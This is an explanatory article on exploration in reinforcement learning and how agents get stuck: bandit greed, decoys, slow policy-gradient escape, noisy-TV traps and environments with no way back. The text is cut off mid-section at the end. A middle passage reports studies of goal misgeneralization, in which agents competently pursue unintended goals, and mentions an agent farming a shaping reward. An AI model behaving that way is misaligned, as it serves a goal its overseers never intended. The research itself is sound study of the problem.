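# How exploration can leave learning agents stuck, and what that means for the reliability of trained agents

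## What exploration is and what it means for an agent to get stuck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores for the results. Nobody shows it the right answers, so it can only discover which actions score well by trying them. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go, to control simulated robots and to train language models.

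A newcomer to a town faces the same problem on a small scale when choosing where to eat each evening. *Decision-Making in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses roughly this example. The diner is the agent, a system that observes a situation and acts. The diner's rule for picking a restaurant is the policy, which in an artificial agent is usually a neural network. The pleasure of one dinner is the reward, a score for a single step. The whole stay is one episode, and the total reward over it is the return. Going back to the best restaurant found so far is exploitation. Trying an unknown one is exploration, which may lead to a bad dinner.

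Exploration pays off later or not at all, so its worth depends on how much the future counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return as a sum in which each later reward shrinks by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so it has no reason to learn anything for later use. A diner's reason to explore likewise depends on future meals. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) contrasts a restaurant in a foreign city, which the diner is unlikely to visit again, with one that has just opened near home. A new dish is worth the risk at the restaurant near home, because the diner can order it many more times if it is good.

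An agent that only exploits is called greedy. Suppose a diner enjoys one restaurant on 70% of evenings and another on 50%, and tries each once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the diner dislikes the better restaurant and likes the worse one. A greedy diner then never returns to the better restaurant, because its average stays at zero while the other's, after one success, always remains above zero. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) describes the same failure in the multi-armed bandit, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Bad luck causes the initial mistake, but the mistake becomes permanent because the diner stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

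### Common ways to explore

The simplest remedy is to act at random occasionally. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. The random choices ignore what the agent has learned, so with two actions and ε = 0.1, the one that looks worse gets 5% of the choices whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration takes the estimates into account by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ is the temperature. In Murphy's comparison, at τ = 1, the weaker action gets 45% of the choices when the estimates are close and practically none when they are far apart. As τ falls towards zero, the agent becomes greedy. The temperature setting in language models works the same way on their choice of words.

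Another family of methods gives a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried. The best known is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". At step t, in its common form, the agent takes the action a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c·√(ln t / N(a))

where Q(a) is the average reward of a so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus. Say that the diner has eaten out 100 times, 90 of them at a favourite with an average of 0.7 and 10 at a rival with an average of 0.4. With c = 1 the favourite scores 0.7 + 0.23 = 0.93 and the rival 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the diner goes to the rival. About seven more mediocre evenings there bring its score back below the favourite's. The formula treats a thin record as grounds for optimism, and it withdraws the optimism as the record fills up. It never withdraws it for good, though. As *Notes on Randomized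 Algorithms* (2020) points out, ln t keeps growing, so that in an endless run the agent tries even a bad option again and again. A single unlucky evening cannot shut a restaurant out forever.

Counting works when there are a handful of options. Where a neural network chooses among actions in millions of situations, designers often reward the policy for staying undecided. Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

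H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. An even split between two actions gives 0.69, a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06, and a policy that always does the same thing gives zero. The training algorithm adds a multiple of H to the return that it maximizes, so a policy pays a price for hardening too early. The price also applies when the policy is right to be certain. For that reason, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, one solution is to let the entropy term fade as learning goes on.

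Random exploration does little if rewards are rare. If a reward lies behind twenty correct choices in a row, each between two actions, an agent choosing at random finds it about once in a million attempts. Intrinsic reward addresses this by adding a bonus for novelty or surprise to the task's reward. One version gives a bonus of 1/√N(s) for reaching a situation s that the agent has met N(s) times. Another, random network distillation, suits situations that never repeat exactly, such as camera images. It trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is small for images like those the agent has already met and large for unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the bonus. The bonus is meant to fade as the agent gets to know its surroundings, leaving the task's reward to guide its behavior.

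### Three meanings of "stuck"

The word "stuck" covers at least three different troubles, and evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence of another.

A learner can stop improving although better behaviour is available. This is premature convergence, and the greedy diner is its smallest example. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, describe a larger one: a shopping assistant that learns from its own purchases. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often. It therefore collects more data about Amazon's pages, becomes better at using them and earns more reward there. In the end it never visits another shop, where prices may be much lower. They state the end point as an equation:

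θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L(Z, θ) ], with the data Z coming from D(θ*)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the model, L for its error, and D(θ*) for the data that a model with the numbers θ* generates by its own behaviour. At such a point the model fits its own experience as well as it can, and further training on that experience changes nothing. The equation can hold whether the behaviour is good or bad. A learner that has found the best possible policy is also at a fixed point, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. So a flat learning curve is not enough to diagnose premature convergence. The diagnosis also requires evidence that a better policy existed and that the learner had stopped trying the actions that lead to it.

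An agent can also explore forever without learning anything useful. This happens when an intrinsic reward doesn't fade. For example, an agent rewarded for surprise may keep watching a television that shows random noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. The greedy diner also got poor results, but from exploring too little. This agent would do better if it explored less or chose better what to explore.

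In the remaining case, learning is over and the finished policy repeats the same states, actions or text without making progress. For example, a robot's policy might have no memory and always take the same action on the same observation. If the robot pulls at a locked door and the door stays shut, the camera shows the same door, so the robot keeps pulling. Some randomness in the policy might break the loop, and so might a memory of the failed attempts, but memory alone may not be enough. Murphy observes that policies with memory typically do not plan actions to gather information, although training across many varied tasks can produce such behaviour. A trained policy therefore may or may not have learned to explore in use, and the random actions that drove its training normally stop when training ends.

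Premature convergence and absorbed exploration are problems in training, while the loop is a problem in use. The distinction is less clear for systems that keep learning from their own interactions after release, as the shopping assistant does. For other systems it matters a good deal, because either kind of problem can occur without the other. A policy that converged too early may never loop, even though it performs worse than it could have, and a policy that is close to the best possible in every situation it met in training may still freeze in a new one. Blaming poor exploration for a loop in use therefore requires an explanation of how one led to the other. The natural candidate is coverage, the share of possible situations that the agent met during training, since an agent that explored too little met too few of them.

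### When the situation changes

For many years, researchers tested most reinforcement learning agents in the same environment they were trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) finds that this practice has produced policies that do badly when the environment changes even slightly. Newer tests use different environments for training and testing. In Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the game's full range of levels. The difference between the training and testing results is called the generalisation gap. A small gap doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned well, because an agent that performs at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero.

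Procgen's standard procedure draws test levels from the same generator as the training levels. Under distribution shift, by contrast, the situations in testing or use differ in kind or frequency from those in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models this shift as a change in how often each level occurs. That definition includes cases where the agent met the troublesome situation in training, but so rarely that it hardly affected what the agent learned.

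Under such a shift, an agent can suffer a capability failure, where it no longer acts competently towards any goal, or goal misgeneralization, where it acts competently towards a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in a single agent. The agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a three-dimensional world where an expert bot led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left the view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered neatly round the obstacles and followed the bot, although it could observe the negative rewards it received. Goal misgeneralization led to the lower score, because following the wrong bot scores far below zero in that world, while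 standing still or wandering usually scores 0 or 1.

Most stuck agents, like the upside-down one, fail in capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explicitly count an agent that "dies or gets stuck" in their platform-game experiments as a capability failure. Their formal test for goal misgeneralization, the other kind of failure, compares two explanations of what the agent did. One is that it was pursuing some reward, and the other is that its behavior came from a mechanism that pursues nothing. The agent's failure is goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable on average. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the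 task. An agent that heads purposefully for the wrong place but could not have done the intended task therefore meets the first definition but not the second.

It matters in practice whether an agent fails through incompetence or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose that the agent plans with an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should help if the agent was incompetent. If it was planning towards the wrong goal, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that the same improvement can do harm, because the agent now reaches that goal more reliably. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) stresses that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in real settings, where pursuing a wrong goal may itself end in incompetent behaviour. Repetitive behaviour doesn't show which failure has occurred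 either. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives a little extra reward for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it over and over. The agent would look stuck in a loop to a spectator, even though it was performing skilfully by the measure used to train it.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof gives certainty about a mechanism. The two-restaurant calculation is a very small proof that the greedy diner gets stuck whenever the first two dinners turn out the unlucky way, and no experiment could overturn it. But a proof applies only to learners that meet its assumptions, such as keeping a separate average for every option, and a large neural network does not store its knowledge that way.

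Experiments can show cause in systems that no proof covers, if the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin, the source of reward, was placed at random during training. If those agents behave differently, that is good evidence that the coin's placement affects what they learn, at least in that game and with that training method. But results in reinforcement learning vary so much between runs that Murphy warns against drawing conclusions from a bare score, and recommends reporting an average that discards the extreme runs, along with an estimate of the uncertainty. The same behaviour can also fit several descriptions. An agent that seems to have learned "go right" may have learned "go to the tall wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "go right".

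Researchers can measure how often a trained agent loops and under which settings, for example by varying the temperature and counting repetitions. These measurements don't show whether exploration during training caused the looping. To test that, researchers would have to train comparable agents with more and less exploration and compare how often they loop, which is expensive for large models and seldom possible for outsiders.

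Reports from agents in use show that a failure occurs outside the laboratory, with real tools and real users. But people write down the failures that annoyed them and rarely the uneventful runs, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens. The cause is also hard to identify, because the model, its instructions and its tools may all have changed since the agent last worked well.

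A conceptual argument can show that a mechanism is coherent and what we should see if it occurs. The shopping assistant that ends up at Amazon is hypothetical, but researchers could test the idea by retraining two copies of such an assistant, one with deliberate visits to other shops and one without, and comparing what each pays for the same goods.

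## Mathematical results: when a learner settles on a poor choice for good

Count a good dinner as a reward of 1 and a bad one as 0. A greedy diner who has given up the 70% restaurant for the 50% one loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a round on average. This happens with probability at least 0.15, so the expected loss is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 a round, forever. The true figure is higher because other unlucky openings end the same way. For example, both restaurants may serve a good dinner at first, and the better one may then serve a few bad ones in a row, so that its average drops below the lowest average the worse one later reaches.

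The average loss of 0.03 per round adds up to 30 over 1,000 rounds, but a typical learner doesn't lose 30. About 15 learners in 100 lose about 200 each. Another 35 lose nothing after the first two rounds, because the option that paid them 0 was the worse one.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best option. It is linear if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which means the learner keeps losing reward at the same average rate. Sublinear regret grows more slowly, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The greedy learner's expected regret here is linear.

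### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies a greedy learner that is less naive than the diner because it uses information about how the options' rewards are related. It starts with a finite list F of possible reward functions, which includes the true function f*. Each function assigns an average reward to every option. In each round, the learner picks the function that best fits the rewards so far (by least squares) and takes the option with the highest average reward under that function. Rewards from one option can therefore be evidence about another.

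Two definitions decide whether this learner fails.

- A worse option a is self-identifiable if it is not the best option under any function f on the list with f(a) = f*(a). In other words, anyone who knew exactly what a pays would know that something else pays more. A problem is self-identifiable if all its worse options are.
- A decoy is a function g on the list whose best option d satisfies g(d) = f*(d) < f*(a*), where a* is the truly best option. The decoy is right about what d pays and wrong to rank it first.

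A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. In the restaurant example, the true averages are 0.7 and 0.5. If the diner thinks the averages could be 0.3 and 0.5, that belief is a decoy, because evenings at the second restaurant confirm its average of 0.5 but can't correct the 0.3 for the first. If the diner instead knows that the two averages sum to 1.2, then after enough evenings at the second restaurant the diner can work out that the first averages 0.7, and will switch to it without deliberately exploring.

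The theorem is that the greedy learner has sublinear regret for all starting data if and only if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy, a learner that starts with one sample of each option will, with positive probability, choose the decoy's option in every later round.

The proof of success uses the gap Γ, the smallest non-zero difference between f* and any other function on the list, at any option. If the learner keeps taking a worse option a, then after roughly K/Γ² tries (ignoring constants and logarithms), where K is the number of options, the average reward of a is very probably within Γ/2 of its true value. Any function that is wrong about a then fits the data worse than f* does, so the learner no longer picks it. The remaining functions are right about a, and by self-identifiability they all rank another option first, so the learner stops taking a.

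For failure, the proof combines two pieces of bad luck. First, the single samples of the other options all happen to land close to the decoy's values. Second, the average of the decoy's option stays close to its true value in all later rounds. As long as both hold, the decoy fits the data better than any rival, so the learner keeps taking the decoy's option and collects no new data about the others. The two events concern different options, which makes them independent, and each has a positive probability. Their product is the probability of permanent failure, and Slivkins and colleagues show that it is at least

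e^(−O(K/Γ²))

where Γ is now the gap around the decoy.

This lower bound can be extremely small. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, it is e^(−200), or about 1 in 10⁸⁷. The direct calculation for the two restaurants gave 0.15, though the comparison is loose because the restaurants' rewards are 0 or 1, while the theorem assumes bell-curve noise. The bound proves that permanent failure is possible but doesn't estimate how often it occurs. Slivkins and colleagues concede that the probability "could be quite low", and they list better constants among the open problems.

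They find decoys in almost all problems of several standard types. For example, a shop might know that its profit is a parabola in the price, 0.5 − (price − 0.6)², but not know the values 0.5 and 0.6. If it sells at 0.5, it earns 0.49. It would earn the same if 0.5 were the best price and 0.49 the highest possible profit, so it has no reason to change its price. It then loses only 0.01 a round. But the shop can get trapped in the same way at a price of 0.2, where it earns 0.34, so being "stuck for good" can mean a small loss or a much larger one.

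Greedy learning has sublinear regret when there are no decoys, but so does any algorithm that avoids options it has already identified as inferior.

The result extends to episodic reinforcement learning, where the learner picks a whole policy for each episode and sees what happens during it. Here, a decoy is a model of the world that correctly predicts everything the learner sees while following the decoy's policy but is wrong about a better policy. Jiang and colleagues' shopping assistant, which ends up buying only from Amazon, could have a model that is accurate about Amazon but too pessimistic about every other shop.

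The theorem requires strong assumptions, though. The list of models must be finite and contain the true one, and the learner must find exactly both the most likely model and the best policy under it. All the models must allow the same outcomes, so the theorem does not cover a case where a door is certainly locked under one model and certainly open under another. The lower bound on the probability of failure also shrinks exponentially with the number of policies, and 20 situations with two actions each already allow about a million policies. The decoy is a good description of what could go wrong in a neural network trained by small adjustments, but the theorem does not give the probability that it will.

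### Where greedy learning works

Greedy learners do well when circumstances keep changing. Suppose a website recommends one product to each visitor, and the payoff is a weighted sum of features of the visitor and the product, with the same unknown weights throughout. If the features vary enough for every product, any rule for choosing products produces enough equations to solve for all the weights, so the learner doesn't need to explore deliberately. Slivkins and colleagues prove that such a problem has no decoys. In principle, very little variation is enough, but the guarantee on regret weakens as the variation shrinks. In earlier work that they cite, where random noise of size σ varies the features, the bound on regret over T rounds is about √T/σ, so halving σ doubles the bound.

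However, variety among visitors helps only if it gives the learner data on the feature whose weight it has wrong. Suppose one product has a feature that no other product has, and the learner believes this feature's weight is −1 when it is really +1. The learner never recommends the product, and it learns nothing about that weight from sales of the others. The benefit of variety also depends on the learner knowing that rewards are a weighted sum of features. If it knows only that similar products yield similar rewards with similar visitors, decoys are again the normal case, however varied the visitors are.

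A greedy learner can also do well when it has a very large number of options. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, studied problems with at least √T options for T rounds. Their greedy learner tries every option once and then always takes the one with the best average. If that average drops below another option's, the learner switches. When many of the options are good, it soon finds one whose average stays high for the rest of the run. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the regret with k options is at most about max(k, T/k), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds and 100 options, this bound is on the order of 100. In their simulations, a greedy learner restricted to a random subset of the options did better than every other algorithm they tried, including UCB, which spent too many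 rounds on mediocre options.

This learner may still settle permanently on an option that isn't the best, but it loses little because that option is nearly as good. This result assumes that the chance of an option lying within ε of the maximum is roughly proportional to ε. For example, if the average rewards of 100 options are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, about five of them lie within 0.05 of the top. The assumption fails when a reward requires twenty correct choices in a row, because only one sequence earns the reward and a greedy learner has no nearly optimal alternatives to settle on.

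### Slow escape from poor policies

Many modern agents keep no average for each option. They adjust the policy directly, by a method called policy gradient. In its plain softmax form, each action a has a number θ(a), and its probability π(a) is proportional to exp(θ(a)). With a single situation, the update is

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η·π(a)·(r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the reward of a, r̄ is the average reward under the current policy, and η sets the step size. Actions that beat the average become likelier. But the push also depends on π(a), so a good action that the policy rarely takes gets only a weak push.

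Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, first removed chance from the problem by letting the learner use the exact rewards of all actions. They proved that the policy then always converges to the best one. After t updates, its expected reward is at most 5/(c²t) below the best possible, where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives the best action at any point in the run. This guarantee can be weak because c can be very small. With c = 0.01, the bound is 50,000/t, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it guarantees nothing for the first 50,000 updates.

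They show this delay in an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions is close to the best policy after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from the second-best action.

This happens because the first update in the slow case favors the second-best action. The average reward is about 0.15, so the best action gets a push proportional to 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085, while the second-best gets one proportional to 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. The second-best action soon takes nearly all the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.9, so the best action has an advantage of only 0.1, and its push is proportional to that advantage multiplied by a probability that has become very small. Anyone who stopped the run after 5,000 updates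 would see a flat curve and could easily mistake the delay for a permanent trap.

The same problem occurs when the starting policy is random rather than hand-picked. Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, ran 20 trials with six actions, random rewards and random starting policies. The learner found the best action quickly from good starts but took many orders of magnitude longer from bad ones. They also proved that, from some starting policies, the time to escape is at least C/(Δ·π(a*)), where C is a constant, Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the next, and π(a*) is the best action's starting probability. Halving that probability therefore doubles the minimum time. When there are many situations, escape can take exponential time even with exact gradients, according to a proof cited in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026).

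The proposed remedies change the factor π(a), which causes the weak push. Mei and colleagues replace softmax with another formula, which turns the factor into π(a)^(1−1/p). With p = 2, an action with probability 0.0001 gets a factor of 0.01, a hundred times what it gets under softmax. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* keeps softmax and weights each term of the update by the action's advantage times −log π(a), which is larger for less probable actions.

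An entropy bonus also helps. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus the policy converges exponentially fast, but to one that keeps some probability on worse actions. In the three-action example, a bonus of weight 0.1 leaves about 27% of the probability on the second-best action. They add that the bonus encourages variety regardless of what the learner is uncertain about, so it doesn't solve the problem of exploration.

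All these guarantees assume that training reaches every situation. Mei and colleagues give a counterexample in which each situation leads only back to itself and training never starts in one of them. The update for that situation is always zero, so the policy's behaviour there never changes. In this simplest case of a coverage gap, the training score can be perfect while the behaviour in the missing situation is arbitrary.

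### Why faster updates can fail for good

In practice, a learner doesn't know the rewards of all actions. It samples one action from its own policy and observes only that action's reward. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares plain softmax gradient with two faster rules in this setting. Natural policy gradient leaves out the factor π(a), and the second rule divides each gradient by its length so that steps don't shrink when the gradient does. With exact rewards, the shortfall shrinks exponentially under both fast rules, but only like 1/t under the plain rule. With sampled actions, the plain rule still converges to the best policy, but each fast rule has a positive probability of converging to any action, however bad.

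The two rules differ in how strongly they reinforce an action that the learner keeps sampling. The sampled versions divide each reward by the probability of the action taken, so that the estimates are right on average. All rewards in this model are positive, so when the learner samples action a, the plain rule raises θ(a) by η·r(a)·(1 − π(a)), which shrinks toward zero as π(a) approaches 1. Natural policy gradient raises it by η·r(a)/π(a), which never falls below η·r(a). Under natural policy gradient, a run of the same poor action therefore makes that action much more likely, which makes the run more likely to continue.

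To measure this, Mei and colleagues defined the committal rate. Suppose the learner samples the same action a in every round t. The committal rate is the largest α for which 1 − π(a), the probability left for all other actions, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. The rate is 1 for plain softmax gradient and infinite for both fast rules. Mei and colleagues proved that a rule is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every action worse than the best one.

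Two examples show why 1 is the dividing line. If the leftover probability in round t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of sampling only action a for n rounds is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which comes to 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, so the learner eventually tries another action. If the leftover probability is instead ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the chance of sampling only a levels off at about 29%, so in about 29% of runs the learner never tries another action.

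A low committal rate is necessary but not enough, since a rule that never changes the policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. There is also a trade-off between speed and reliability for any rule that commits equally quickly to the best action and to some worse one. Either it is certain to reach the best policy but converges no faster than 1/t, or it can converge faster but may fail permanently. Mei and colleagues found a rule that is both fast and safe, but it subtracts from the rewards a number between the best reward and the second best. A learner would need to know most of what it was trying to learn before it could choose that number.

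A more practical solution is to train several times and keep the best run. If one run fails with probability 0.3, ten independent runs all fail about six times in a million. Mei and colleagues use the theory to explain why the same training program gives very different results from different random starts. They point out that TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms, derive from natural policy gradient. The explanation is plausible but untested in this form. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, and Mei and colleagues leave open what such limits do when actions are sampled. Their analysis also assumes noise-free rewards. Noise is unlikely to help the learner, but they don't claim that their results still hold with it.

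### Environments with no way back

The learners described so far always had the chance to correct their mistakes. The diner could return to the better restaurant on any evening. Much of reinforcement learning theory also assumes that every situation can be reached from every other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and the danger then comes from exploring too much.

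An agent has strong asymptotic optimality if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value still attainable, with probability 1. This is a very strong guarantee, but an agent that has fallen into a pit with no exit meets it, because nothing it could do there would be better.

Under one further assumption, with probability 1, every event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

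This is because such an agent can never stop trying things. If it stopped pressing a certain red button for good, there would still be a possible world that matches everything it has seen so far and in which the next press brings the highest reward forever. In that world the agent would fall short of the best attainable value, which breaks the guarantee. So it has to keep pressing the button from time to time. The further assumption, that the true environment does not already offer nearly maximal rewards forever, is needed because otherwise no other world could offer much more. If each press carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 presses is about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving endless presses is zero.

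Agents with this guarantee exist in theory, so the theorem has cases to apply to. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which explores more readily the more it expects to learn, and proves that Inq meets the standard as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead. Ordinary agents don't meet it. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that an epsilon-greedy agent whose random actions become rarer over time can miss features of the world that show up only at ever longer intervals. The theorem shows that no agent can be both guaranteed to learn the best behaviour everywhere and safe while it learns. It doesn't predict that practical agents, which lack that guarantee, will destroy themselves.

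In the other outcome, the agent is "incapacitated", meaning that from some time on it never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues defend this strong word with the example of a mental hospital. Even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so someone who has no such means has lost much else too. This reasoning is fair for an agent at large in the world, but a robot in a well-padded laboratory would also count as incapacitated, and its owners might be content with that.

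An agent can avoid the theorem's result by asking for help, but its guarantee is then weaker. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor, who picks the actions for a while. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing agents with the stronger guarantee.

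Mentee leaves exploration to its mentor, so exploration is safe only if the mentor avoids dangerous actions, knowingly or not. Mentee also does not promise to learn the best behaviour everywhere. Its guarantee holds even if it never finds a better option that the mentor has missed.

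## Experiments during training: noise, misleading rewards and endless point-scoring

Researchers can learn little from the proofs of permanent failure about the neural networks that play video games or control robot arms, so they train such networks and watch what happens. Agents in these experiments stop achieving anything useful for at least three reasons. Some find a source of endless noise and stay with it. Some meet so few rewards, or so many small penalties, that doing nothing scores better than anything else they have tried. Others score points forever in a way their designers never intended. These agents can look alike because they all repeat themselves, but a fix for one problem may not help with another, or may make it worse.

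### Noise that pays forever

The simplest curious agent has a second neural network that forecasts its next observation. Its intrinsic reward is the squared error of the forecast:

r = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

where s′ is the next observation and ŝ′ is the forecast. As the network gets to know a room, the errors shrink and the reward fades.

Suppose, however, that one pixel on a screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The best forecast is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25, compared with an average of 0.5 for always forecasting 0. Further training can't reduce this error, so an agent rewarded by its squared error receives 0.25 per step for as long as it watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. If the rewards in an unexplored room add up to only 10 before they fade, an agent that maximizes this reward should stay at the screen.

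Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace both the method and its weakness to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. They also describe the experiment that made the noisy television well known. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put one in a maze and gave the agent a remote control, so that one of its actions produced unpredictable pictures. The agent used inverse-dynamics curiosity, which predicts only the image features that the agent can affect. This should filter out things like leaves blowing in the wind, but it doesn't filter out a television that the agent controls, so the agent was still vulnerable to the trap.

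Burda and colleagues responded with random network distillation. Its errors concern only the current image, not the next one, so in principle they can shrink to zero even for random images. Another supposed remedy was to train an ensemble of forecasting networks and reward the agent for their disagreement. All the networks should eventually forecast 0.5 for the random pixel, so the reward should vanish.

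Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested these remedies in two kinds of environment. In MiniGrid, a small world of connected rooms, they changed an action that had done nothing so that it filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Random network distillation explored well without this noise and poorly with it, while the ensemble still explored well with it. In the video games Mario and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Agents using inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation or the ensemble all got stuck triggering the photographs. In Mario, the ensemble did considerably worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs.

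Their explanation is that these methods break down when the trap contains very many new images. A network can learn any one image, but if nearly every press of the button brings a new one, the network may not learn them fast enough for the reward to fade. So even if a method is immune in the long run, an agent using it may spend an entire training run of realistic length at the television.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap in an unmodified game, not just with an artificial button that produces random photographs. In Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze and robs banks, which move to random places each time the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent rewarded only by inverse-dynamics curiosity explored at first, then drove in and out perpetually, dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict the banks' new locations or the explosions. Most of the other methods seemed relatively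 unaffected, although they didn't explore the maze particularly well.

### Subtracting the noise

The remedy that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose is to forecast the noise as well. Their network has two outputs, one for the next observation and one for the variance v that it expects around that forecast. The reward becomes

r = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² − η·v

where η is a weight. For the random pixel, the network learns to forecast 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A new but learnable room still pays, as long as the network doesn't mistake its ignorance for noise.

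The training rule discourages the network from treating everything as unpredictable. For a single pixel, the network minimizes error/v + λ·ln v, where v is the predicted variance and λ is another weight. Raising v reduces the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1 and an error of 0.25, the sum is 2.0 at v = 0.05, −0.39 at v = 0.25 and 0.25 at v = 1. The sum is lowest when v equals the true variance, 0.25, so overstating the variance increases it.

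With this reward, agents in MiniGrid explored almost as well with the television as without it, and in Mario and Space Invaders they did much better than the other agents when the television was present. But the method depends on λ, which sets how readily the network attributes an error to noise. In one MiniGrid test with λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the television and only 5 with it. Someone who chose λ = 1 and tested only without noise would see a modest loss and not suspect that the method no longer protected the agent from noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which a curious agent seeks out.

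### Paying for progress instead of error

Another approach pays the agent when its forecasts improve. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the difference between the expected error of the forecasting network before its latest update and its error now, both on a logarithmic scale:

r = E[ln(old error)] − ln(new error)

If an update cuts the error in some corridor from 0.25 to 0.05, the reward there is ln 5, or about 1.6. For the random pixel, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the reward is ln 1 = 0. The reward is also zero in a corridor that the network has already mastered. Schmidhuber had already proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time in 1991. Hou and colleagues added a way to estimate the earlier error with modern networks.

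Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict the average error that the previous version of the forecasting network made for a given observation and action. They do this instead of keeping a copy of the old network and running it on the new observation, because a single old forecast may happen to be better than the new one, which would make the reward negative even though the network had learned something. The agent stores each error in a short queue, and after a fixed number of steps both networks update. The forecasting network learns from the stored observations and the error network from the queue, which holds errors made before the update.

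Assuming Gaussian noise, they prove that this reward is at least a constant times the information gained, and that when one is zero so is the other. They call the relation monotone, but a lower bound doesn't show that a larger gain in information always brings a larger reward.

In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, some pictures always led to the same next picture and others led to a random one. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The variance method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and gave larger rewards for the random pictures until then. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places, the learning-progress agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when one of its own actions produced random photographs, the best result in each setting. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from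 earlier situations did slightly better.

Hou and colleagues also used a standard task in which a car has to swing itself out of a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and gave the agent random numbers instead of the car's true position and speed.

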